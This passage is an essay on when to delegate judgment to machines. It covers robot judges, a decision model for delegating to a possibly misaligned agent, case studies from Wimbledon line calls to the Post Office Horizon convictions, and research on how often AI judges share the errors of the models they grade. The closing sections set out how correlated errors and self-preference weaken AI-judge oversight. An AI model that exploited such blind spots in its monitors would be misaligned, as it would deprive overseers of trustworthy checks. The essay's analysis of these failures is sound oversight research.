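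In the other case, the judge is 90 percent confident in a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake, and 10 percent confident in a theory on which ruling for the defendant would be a huge one. Suppose the minor mistake counts as 1 and the huge one as 50. Ruling for the plaintiff then has an expected loss of 0.9 (0.9 × 1), and ruling for the defendant has an expected loss of 5 (0.1 × 50). A machine that followed only the more likely theory would still rule for the defendant. Cox warns that this calculation is not always possible, because mistakes under different theories may not be measurable on the same scale.

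Cox would ask about "scope of choice", meaning how much to settle at once, instead of whether humans or machines decide better. The designers of a self-driving car have to settle a great deal in advance, because nobody can deliberate during a crash. Courts may exist partly to confront hard cases, which is a reason to decide them one at a time. Cox does not claim to know the right scope in general. She allows that a machine that remained uncertain about its goals and asked people questions might be suitable even in court. She also suggests that judges could use language models to test their own moral reasoning.

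Her objection is strongest against a machine with one fixed theory. A machine that weighed several theories might handle uncertainty more consistently than a person, so the objection doesn't defend human judges as such. But it does show a gap in the case for delegation, because people who don't know which decisions are better can't yet tell which judge is better.

### Abilities that machines were not expected to have

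The claim that machines can eventually decide everything better than humans rests mainly on their record. Machines have often matched abilities that people had said required human judgment. Kieffaber (2025) begins an article on robot judges with chess, where today's best human player could play the strongest program ten thousand times without a win or a draw.

A more recent example is legal writing. In 2019 Volokh conceded that programs might never write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity. Cox reports that people have since given language models the briefs from real cases and found the results convincing, at least at first. One of them, Adam Unikowsky, wrote in 2024 that Claude could already act as a Supreme Court justice.

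Cox herself is more cautious. She calls legal AI "superficially impressive" and warns that models still make things up and that their work is hard to validate. A model may write as well as a lawyer without being as reliable, because a well-written opinion can still rest on an invented source.

In chess, unlike in judging, the result of each game shows who played better. Developers can train a model more easily on a task with a clear score, so models may not improve as quickly at other kinds of judgment.

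The record of failed predictions is good evidence against claims that machines will never acquire a particular skill. It is weaker evidence that they will acquire every skill, because it leaves out the skills they still lack. Moor's advice to investigate each kind of decision separately fits the evidence better than a general rule does. The record also has no bearing on consent, which does not depend on skill.

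### A model of when to delegate

Even a very capable machine may want something different from the people it serves. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, offer a mathematical model of when to delegate to such an agent. They presented it at IASEAI '26, a conference on safe and ethical AI. The model has a principal, Alice, who can make a decision herself or leave it to an agent, Bob. Her choice depends on three things:

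- accuracy, or how close Bob's beliefs are to the truth
- alignment, or how closely his goals match hers
- reach, or which options and problems are open to him

Alice is uncertain about all three, and she should delegate if she expects the results to be better by her own values.

This example simplifies one of theirs. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 points, or leave it shut and get nothing. The average is 2, so on her own she opens it. A perfectly aligned assistant who knew no more than she does would do the same. Bob knows more, because he learns one value that the box does not contain. But he dislikes opening boxes, and opens one only if he expects the points to outweigh his dislike. The table shows what Alice gets on average after each clue if Bob's dislike is worth 1 point or 3.

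| Bob's clue | Alice always opens | Bob, dislike of 1 | Bob, dislike of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not −5 | 5.5 | 5.5 (opens) | 5.5 (opens) |
| Not 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 (opens) | 0 (leaves shut) |
| Not 8 | −1 | 0 (leaves shut) | 0 (leaves shut) |
| Average | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.83 |

With the milder dislike, Bob is a better delegate than the perfectly aligned assistant because he avoids the bad bet when the box cannot contain 8. With the stronger dislike, he also refuses a good bet, so Alice does better without him. In the original example, Bob is equally likely to overvalue opening by 4 points or undervalue it by 3. Alice would average 1.92 points by delegating to him, so she should keep the decision, as Herrmann and colleagues also conclude.

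Greater reach can make up for poor alignment too. In another example from the paper, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she can choose among three boxes and he can also reach two better ones. Alice averages 0.67 points per box on her own and 1.90 through Bob, so she would gain even if he kept a point each time. In principle, she could gain by delegating to an agent who was trying to harm her, if his worst option was better for her than her own best. Greater reach can also make delegation much worse if it gives the agent harmful options that she lacks.

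A judge's fee can also change whether that judge should be preferred. Herrmann and colleagues describe a cautious Bob who decides whether to open boxes containing −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and conclude that Alice should hire him for $50. In expected dollars she should not, because Bob's choices earn her an average of only $22.92 per box. He opens half the boxes, so even if she paid him only when he opened one, the fee would average $25 per box.

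Their main result is a contrast between delegating some decisions and delegating all of them. If Alice and Bob share the same values, she should let him make every possible decision only if she totally trusts him. This means that whenever she learns that Bob expects a quantity X to be at least t, she expects that too:

E_Alice[X | E_Bob(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every t.

If Alice's and Bob's values may differ, the condition is stricter. For any two options, Bob would have to prefer whichever one Alice would prefer if she knew his beliefs and goals.

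Delegating a limited set of decisions requires much less. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of rain when rain is certain and 40 percent when it is certain to stay dry. He is so underconfident that even when rain is certain, he would refuse to pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains. But if Alice has no idea whether it will rain, she will never do worse on average by letting him make all her bets on rain.

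The model treats Alice and Bob as perfectly consistent decision makers, which neither people nor language models are. It still helps correct the idea that the more capable judge should always decide, because Bob knows exactly as much when he loses Alice points as when he gains them for her. It also gives little support to handing over every judgment at once.

### Better by whose standard

Each version of the argument depends on what "better" means, and supporters of robot judges disagree about that. Volokh would measure how well a judge persuades. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, wants to measure accuracy, and notes that Kieffaber uses predictability. These measures can conflict, since a judge who always ruled for the defendant would be perfectly predictable but often wrong.

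Even accuracy can depend on a human choice. Hasday's clearest example of an accurate robot judge is the system that calls balls and strikes in minor league baseball. Human umpires get about 8 percent of these calls wrong, and even critics of the machine concede that it is more accurate. But when a pitch just clips the bottom front edge of the strike zone, umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect, although it is arguably a strike under the written rule. On those pitches, the machine is more accurate only if the league decides that the written rule is the right standard.

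Sometimes a machine does better than human judges on several measures at once. Hasday cites research on bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by 14.4 to 24.7 percent while jailing as many defendants as judges did, or jail 18.5 to 41.9 percent fewer defendants with no increase in crime. Someone who cared only about crime and jailing would prefer the algorithm without having to decide which mattered more. They would need another measure if they also cared how jailing was distributed among different groups, and the algorithm might not do better on that measure.

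The formal model has a human standard built in, because every number in the table is a value to Alice. By his own values, Bob does best when he decides for himself, even with the stronger dislike. Alice can use the model to judge whether Bob serves her goals well, but not to decide what those goals should be.

Humans can set the standard for judging without making each judgment themselves. Hasday suggests testing a robot judge by how well its rulings match those that human appellate judges make when they review lower courts. By that test, the robot could prove more accurate than the lower-court judges and replace them, but it could not prove more accurate than the appellate judges, because any disagreement with them would count as its error. Volokh's panel could recognize a robot judge as somewhat better than the panel's own members, since people can often recognize a better argument than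 they could have written.

For some questions, the correct answer doesn't depend on human judgment. A witness either saw the defendant or did not, and a machine could be right about such things more often than any human judge. People still decide that the outcome of a trial should depend on what the witness saw, but a machine could be better than they are at determining what that was.

The argument is weakest when applied to choosing the standard itself. As with Moor's basic values, nobody can show that a machine or a person chooses standards well without relying on a further standard. People's claim to choose therefore has to rest on something other than skill, such as the right to decide the rules they will live under.

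## Cases where authority passed from experts to machines

Machines have already taken over some judgments from experts, but better accuracy has seldom been enough by itself. The six cases here involve simple formulas, ball-tracking cameras, proof-checking programs, an AI model that reads mammograms and, as a warning, an accounting program that British courts trusted when they convicted hundreds of innocent people.

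| Case | Who judged before | What can show an error | Appeal | What people kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical prediction | Clinicians and parole boards | What the person later did | Clinicians can overrule the formula | Usually the whole decision |
| Wimbledon line calls | Line judges | Film of the bounce | None for players | Chair umpires and a standby crew |
| Baseball pitches | Home plate umpires | Separate measurement of the pitch | From the umpire to the machine | The first call on every pitch |
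| Mathematical proofs | Expert referees | A second checking program | Anyone can rerun the check | Stating theorems and understanding proofs |
| Breast screening | Two radiologists | Biopsies and later cancers | Radiologists can overrule the AI | The decision to call a woman back |
| Post Office accounts | Courts, after proof that the computer worked | Internal error records | A defense in court | The verdict |

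### Formulas that out-predicted clinicians

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people whom Illinois had released on parole. To predict who would succeed, he counted how many of 21 facts about each person, such as age, crime and earlier offenses, were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at identifying people who would succeed but much worse at identifying those who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the earliest such comparison they know of.

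The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas in a 1954 book, and the formulas did at least as well as the experts in all of them. William Grove and four colleagues later analyzed 136 studies, on subjects from psychiatric diagnosis to bankruptcy, and published the full results in 2000. They counted one method as better only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. By this measure, the formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in eight, and the other 64 were roughly even. The experts usually had all the information the formula used, and more. Their experience made little difference, and the eight studies in which they did better had nothing obvious in common.

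The results for diagnosis alone are less one-sided. In the few direct comparisons, simple rules for detecting a disease have rarely beaten doctors overall. The rules tend to miss fewer cases than doctors but raise more false alarms, or the reverse, so the better method depends on which mistake is worse.

Experts often remained part of the process. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, a scale with 30 items correctly identified 90 percent of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52 percent. But many of the items were the psychiatrists' own ratings of their patients. The psychiatrists observed patients well enough to provide useful information, but the scale was better at combining it.

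Grove and Meehl found in 1996 that most professionals still relied on their own judgment. Some clinicians objected that statistics ignore what is unique about a patient. Grove and Meehl asked how a patient would react if a doctor recommended an operation but refused to say how often it worked, on the ground that every patient is unique. Other clinicians thought formulas were cold and degrading. Grove and Meehl replied that a doctor can choose a treatment by statistics and still talk to the patient with sympathy.

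Clinicians had a better objection, which Meehl himself had raised. If a formula gave a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the movies on Friday, anyone who then learned that he was in a hip cast with a broken leg would overrule it. Clinicians believe they often notice such facts. Grove and Meehl answer that clinicians and the formula score the same whenever they agree, so if clinicians were usually right when they overruled it, they would be more accurate overall.

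This answer is too hasty, as Grove and Meehl go on to acknowledge, because clinicians may also disagree with a formula when they weigh the same facts inconsistently. For example, a clinician might disagree with the formula 100 times. In 10 of these cases she has noticed something the formula leaves out, like a broken leg, and she is right eight times. In the other 90 she has only been inconsistent, and she is right 35 times. In total she is right 43 times and the formula 57, even though most of her deliberate overrides were correct. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that separated the two kinds of disagreement. They would let clinicians override the formula if deliberate overrides turn out to help, but only for very clear reasons.

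Insurers accepted statistical prediction sooner than clinicians did. When an insurance company's doctor disagrees with a strong statistical finding, the company follows the statistics. One likely reason is that an insurer can calculate what its mistakes cost. According to Grove and Meehl, clinicians notice the cases in which they would have corrected the formula and overlook those in which they would have changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

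### Line calls at Wimbledon

Individual clinicians could decide whether to use a formula, but Wimbledon's line judges had no such choice about electronic line calling. The All England Club, which runs the tournament, tested the live system there in 2024. That October it announced that the technology would make every "out" and "fault" call from 2025, as Associated Press' *Wimbledon tennis tournament replaces line judges with AI technology* (2024) reported. In the announcement on the ATP Tour website, the club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, called the system "sufficiently robust" based on those tests. Players had already relied on ball tracking for years to challenge human calls.

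When Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an automated system, it kept the rule that a ball touching the line is in. Engineers can compare the system's calls with high-speed film of the bounce. But players can no longer appeal calls, according to Particle.news' *Wimbledon Debuts Fully Automated Line Calls, Ending Traditional Line Judges*.

When Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic line calling, it kept 80 of the 300 to help the chair umpires and to take over if the system failed (Crowley, 2025, Reuters). In the first year, somebody switched off part of the system by mistake during a fourth-round match, and nobody called a ball that had landed out. The chair umpire had the point replayed, although the correct call would have given one player the game. People on standby help only if they notice the failure and have the authority to correct it.

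### How baseball changed the strike zone

A baseball umpire calls a pitch a strike if it passes through the strike zone and the batter doesn't swing. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here’s How* explains that since 1996 the top of the zone had been the midpoint between the batter's shoulders and the top of his uniform pants. That midpoint depended on his stance as he prepared to swing, so crouching lowered the zone.

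For the 2026 season, Major League Baseball let players appeal the umpire's ball and strike calls to an automated system, and it changed the strike zone to suit that system. MLB's published rules define the zone as a flat rectangle as wide as home plate, with its top at 53.5 percent of the batter's height and its bottom at 27 percent. Independent testers measure the players, and the league certifies their heights. For a batter who is six feet tall, the zone runs from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground, however he stands. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that a player who crouches low will therefore face a larger zone than he is used to.

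CBS Sports' *How does MLB's ball-strike challenge system work?* reports that the league repeatedly adjusted the percentages in the minor leagues and also tested a three-dimensional zone. The players' union (MLBPA) found in its *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison* that the new zone would have a lower top and a higher bottom for many hitters, though not all. The league could instead have used cameras to estimate each batter's stance, but the estimate would have varied from pitch to pitch, and players could have disputed it much more easily than a certified height.

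Under the rules on Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, the system judges a pitch as it crosses the middle of the plate rather than the front. Hasday's example, a pitch that just clips the bottom front edge of the zone, is now a ball because it has dropped too low by the time it reaches the middle. For that pitch, the league changed the rule to match how umpires had been calling it.

*Automated Balls and Strikes*, from the umpire-grading site Umpire Scorecards, calls the change to the strike zone "a formal redefinition of what a strike is," and the site now measures umpires against the new zone. An umpire who still calls the old zone perfectly will make mistakes by the new standard. The machine can also be wrong if its cameras misplace the ball, but it can no longer be wrong about a batter's stance.

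Umpires still call every pitch first. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge if it succeeds. By mid-June 2026, players had challenged 4,452 calls and overturned 53.3 percent of them, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*. Catchers won 59.4 percent of their challenges and batters 47.4 percent. These figures don't show how often umpires are wrong, because players challenge only calls they doubt. Once a team has lost its challenges, the umpire's calls are final again. A catcher can then benefit from "framing", or catching a pitch so that it looks like a strike.

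### Proofs too long for referees

Mathematicians traditionally accept a proof after other experts have read and followed it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem, that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no neighboring countries share a color. They reduced all possible maps to well over a thousand arrangements, which a computer then checked. Nobody could repeat the computer's checks by hand, and some mathematicians doubted that the result should count as a proof.

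In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim from 1611 that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. A panel of 12 referees spent years on the proof and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales responded by starting to rewrite the proof in a formal language, so that a program could check each step against the rules of logic. He and his collaborators finished in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already done the same for the four color theorem in 2005.

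A program that checks proofs can be small enough for people to inspect, and other programs can repeat its work, so it doesn't matter how reliable a proof's author is or whether the author is human. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* reports that in February 2026, mathematicians and an AI model called Gauss formally verified the proofs that had won Maryna Viazovska the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. The checker would have rejected any step that Gauss got wrong.

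The checker cannot confirm that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant. If Hales had defined "packing" wrongly, the checker could have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People therefore still have to read the definitions and the final statement, which is much less work than reading the whole proof.

Mathematicians no longer insist that a person follow every step of a proof before they accept it. But the machine check is stricter than the old one, and the theorems stayed the same.

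In September 2026 the debate turned to what proofs are for. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao (2026) published a declaration he had signed with 24 other Fields medallists. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, which they consider the main goal. They warned that companies rush to announce results without isolating the new ideas or properly citing earlier work. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

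Tim Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but thinks the declaration comes close to treating one motive as the right one. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding largely to solve problems. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind objects on different grounds in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb fully.

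None of this is a reason for humans to keep judging whether proofs are correct. Mathematicians have to do their own understanding, and a machine that checks a proof has not done it for them, just as a machine cannot overcome a victim's resentment on her behalf. There is still a judgment to make about which explanations are good. Grant Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had. A machine might learn to predict which explanations help people, but its predictions would still have to be tested by whether people understood.

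### Breast screening with a radiologist still present

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported a randomized trial of about 106,000 women that compared this practice with AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a model scored each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. Most scans went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

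In one trial, radiologists with AI support found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI support reduced the number of readings by 44 percent.

The trial had an unusually good way to check outcomes. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious area is cancer, but only women whom the radiologists call back have one. To find cancers that screening missed, the researchers counted those diagnosed before the next screening. The AI group had 12 percent fewer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence that the new arrangement was not much worse at catching dangerous cancers, but weaker evidence that it was better.

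The AI in this trial made the final decision on how much human attention each scan received, and so replaced many second readings. A radiologist still decided whether to call the woman back. No group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show how much the remaining radiologist contributed. That contribution could also shrink over time if radiologists who rely on AI lose some of their skill.

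### The Post Office and its accounts

The British Post Office introduced an accounting program called Horizon in 1999. It ran in local branches whose managers, the subpostmasters, generally had to repay any shortfall. Faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as real and prosecuted subpostmasters for theft, fraud and false accounting.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, asked for views on replacing the section, according to Computer Weekly. The Post Office argued for the change, which would make its prosecutions easier, according to Solicitors Journal. The commission concluded that the section served no useful purpose, and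 Parliament repealed it. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise, as Law Gazette explains.

A subpostmaster who suspected a fault in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, had to find evidence of it. But the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the system's internal records, and the Post Office often failed to disclose problems. An accused person could in principle challenge the software, but few had the means to do so.

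Law Gazette puts the total at more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015. Solicitors Journal counts more than 700, which is close to the number from the Post Office's own prosecutions. Other prosecutors were responsible for the rest. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had been unreliable, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal began overturning convictions in large numbers. In 2024 Parliament passed a special Act that quashed most of the remaining convictions. *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (Davies-Jones, 2026) reports that by October 2025 officials had assessed 1,002 cases and identified 611 people whose convictions the Act had quashed.

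Lawmakers have been slower to change the rule of evidence. The Ministry of Justice announced a review of it in January 2025 (Law Gazette). In February 2026 the House of Lords considered an amendment to restore section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A revised amendment in March would remove the presumption and require court rules that give people a reasonable chance to challenge computer evidence (Parallel Parliament). In the March debate, Lord Beamish complained that the presumption was still in place and asked the minister to address the issue in the criminal and civil procedure rules (Parallel Parliament).

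The government has argued that the main cause was the deliberate failure to investigate and disclose faults, which no rule about computers could wholly prevent. This argument has some merit, because even under section 69 a Post Office witness might have assured the court that Horizon worked. But section 69 would at least have given the defense an assurance to question. The presumption let courts rely on Horizon before anyone had shown that it was reliable.

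### What the successes share

How much authority passed to machines depended less on the strength of the evidence than on who could order the change and who would bear the consequences of mistakes. Clinicians kept most of their authority despite the evidence from 136 studies, while a single club replaced Wimbledon's line judges after testing at one tournament.

In all the successful cases, people could discover the machine's errors without relying on the machine. Some people on parole reoffended, some missed cancers became obvious within a couple of years, and events settled each question in forecasting contests. Checking outcomes protects people only if someone independent can do it. Horizon's errors were discoverable too, but the people with the strongest reason to look for them could not see the records.

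In two of the six cases, authority passed only because people changed the standard. Baseball's new strike zone no longer depends on the batter's stance, which a machine could not have judged beyond dispute, and the new rule of evidence meant prosecutors no longer had to show that Horizon worked. The league was entitled to change the zone because the rules of baseball define a strike. Players may dislike the new zone, but the league cannot be wrong about where it is. Parliament was also entitled to change the rules of evidence, but doing so could not make it true that money was missing from a branch.

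Judgments about what people want share some of the features common to the successful cases, because researchers can compare a machine's predictions with people's own answers. This check isn't possible for a patient like S, who can no longer answer.

Judgments about alignment have fewer known outcomes to be checked against, since good behavior alone does not show that a system is aligned. Burgess had records of 3,000 people the state had released, including how they later behaved. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems that had a real chance to betray the people they served and whose aims were later established.

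A developer that cannot measure alignment may be tempted to call a system aligned if it scores well with an AI judge, much as baseball defined the strike zone by the batter's height. The score would also be easy to measure and hard to dispute, but the developer could still be wrong about the system, as the Post Office was about the missing money.

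## How often AI judges share the errors of the models they judge

A developer that doubts one AI judge can ask another, but the second helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a chatbot tells someone who missed a dose of a medicine that it is safe to double the next one. If both judges learned the same mistake from the same websites as the chatbot, they will approve the reply, and their agreement will make the developer more confident in a dangerous answer.

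The value of a second opinion depends on error correlation, which is how much more often two judges are wrong on the same items than they would be by chance.

### The arithmetic of shared error

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) considers two models that judge the same false claims. A model errs when it accepts a claim, and the two models share an error when both accept the same one. Their error rates are p₁ and p₂.

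For each claim, give a model 1 if it errs and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the two models' scores gives 1 only when both err, so the average of these products is the shared-error rate. Subtracting p₁p₂, the overlap that chance alone would produce, leaves the covariance of the two scores. The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives:

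shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

Suppose one judge accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent. The table shows how often both accept the same false claim, and how many of the better judge's mistakes the other judge exposes by disagreeing. The three middle rows use correlations measured between language models.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Shared error | Better judge's mistakes exposed |
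|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.56 | 4.2% | 17% |
| 0.69 (highest possible) | 5.0% | 0% |

The rate of shared error cannot exceed 5 percent here, because the better judge is wrong no more often than that. The rate is ten times as high in the last row as in the first, although neither judge is less accurate.

### Judges from different families

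Developers often choose a judge from a different company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families on five datasets. They took each model's verdicts from its text answers and from probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity.

With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but shared error differed little, at 9.8 percent of false claims within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another kind of probe, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, while shared error was slightly higher across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent. This is partly because two families contained only one model each, and those models, which were less accurate than average, appeared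 only in cross-family pairs. Even without them, the lower correlation corresponded to only about one percentage point less shared error, while shared error ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs.

These models were wrong about a fifth of the time, so chance alone produced much of the overlap. The formula implies that correlation matters more when judges are more accurate. If two judges both err on 20 percent of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes about a sixth of their shared errors. If both err on 1 percent, the same change removes more than a quarter. More accurate judges share fewer errors, but the chance that a second judge repeats a mistake does not fall below about ρ, however accurate the judges become.

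### Contradictions as evidence of shared error

The formula requires the judges' error rates, and measuring those requires someone to know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check, the consistency floor, that works without this knowledge. It presents claims in pairs of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if two judges each accept both, they have shared an error.

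In their example, two judges consider 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check proves a shared error rate of at least 6 percent. In the other four, both reject the true claim. The check misses these errors because the judges' answers are consistent, just as they would be if both judges had got the pair right.

After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the lower bound captured 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the dataset. It tends to capture a smaller share when a judge has learned to answer consistently, because such a judge rarely contradicts itself even when it is wrong.

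However the verdicts are counted, they cannot prove that two judges share few errors, though they can prove that the judges share at least some number. If the other claim in a pair were the true one, every verdict would stay the same, but the judges' agreement on the truth would become a shared error. Proving that they share few errors would require outside information about which claims are true, or an assumption about how the judges err. Assuming that they err independently would beg the question.

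### Inflated scores for similar models

Shared errors also distort the grades an AI judge gives another model's answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

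They then used the best model from each company to mark the others, treating its answers as the correct ones. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

In a simplified example, a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and grades other models by whether their answers match its own. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and misses all 20 that the judge misses. On 12 of those 20, it gives the same wrong answer as the judge, so the judge awards it 72 points instead of 60. A stronger model gets all 80 right, plus ten that the judge misses. The judge marks those ten wrong, but it marks six of the stronger model's ten wrong answers as correct because they match its own, so the stronger model scores 86 instead of 90. The judge therefore reports a gap of 14 points between the two models when the real gap is 30.

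Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own, whoever built them. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right, or both wrong, on 82 percent of questions by chance, so the researchers measured only the similarity beyond that. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, scored a small Qwen model at 71 percent and a large Llama model at 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 percent to 41. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The researchers also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

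Many AI judges favor related models, but not all do. This favoritism is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes several attempts to separate favoritism from differences in quality. Among judges of images and text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of favoritism in nine of 12 pairings of Qwen models. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six judges favored their own answers, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no bias, and two judges marked down models that generate text the way they do. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong favoritism among the frontier models it used as judges.

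A judge from another model family can still be the better choice. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that judges from a different family often improved results more than judges from the same family, partly because models tend to accept solutions that resemble their own reasoning. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested judges with misleading cues, such as a claim that most people prefer a certain answer. A second model from the same family recovered only part of the accuracy lost to these cues, and the best outside model depended on the type of cue.

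### Panels of frontier models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) is the most recent test and includes some of the strongest judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were asked to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs, and each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.56, and two judges were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. These figures imply that when one judge is wrong, each of the others has about a 60 percent chance of being wrong too.

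By a standard formula, a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these three are equivalent to about 1.4. Using models from different companies did not help, since the correlation was 0.42 across all six frontier models tested and 0.40 among three Gemini models, all from Google. Mixing strong and weak models did help, since a frontier model's errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of a small open model.

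But adding more independent judges does not always make a panel more accurate. Adding five small models to the six frontier ones doubled the panel's effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, all the models were less accurate and the mixed panel did best.

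*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same pattern in nine somewhat older models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 percent. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies.

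Measuring how often pairs of judges share errors can also understate how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent expected from their pairwise correlations, so no vote among their answers could be right on more than 94.8 percent. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 17 problems.

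By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while those of a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. The sample is small, but the result suggests that capable models need not make the same errors on every kind of work. A developer would have to measure the correlation for the task at hand.

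### Why separate makers produce the same mistakes

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In the 1970s, they proposed having several teams write the same program separately and taking the majority result, so that one team's mistake wouldn't decide the outcome. This works best if the programs fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence with 27 programmers at two universities, who worked without communicating. Each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. In a million test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Most of the joint failures came from a few kinds of mistake, notably in certain geometric calculations.

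In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. On a million inputs, two or more of the 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

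Majority voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tested it on every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. A majority vote corrects a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but not one that two share, so it can make a system much more reliable while leaving the errors that its designers are least likely to notice.

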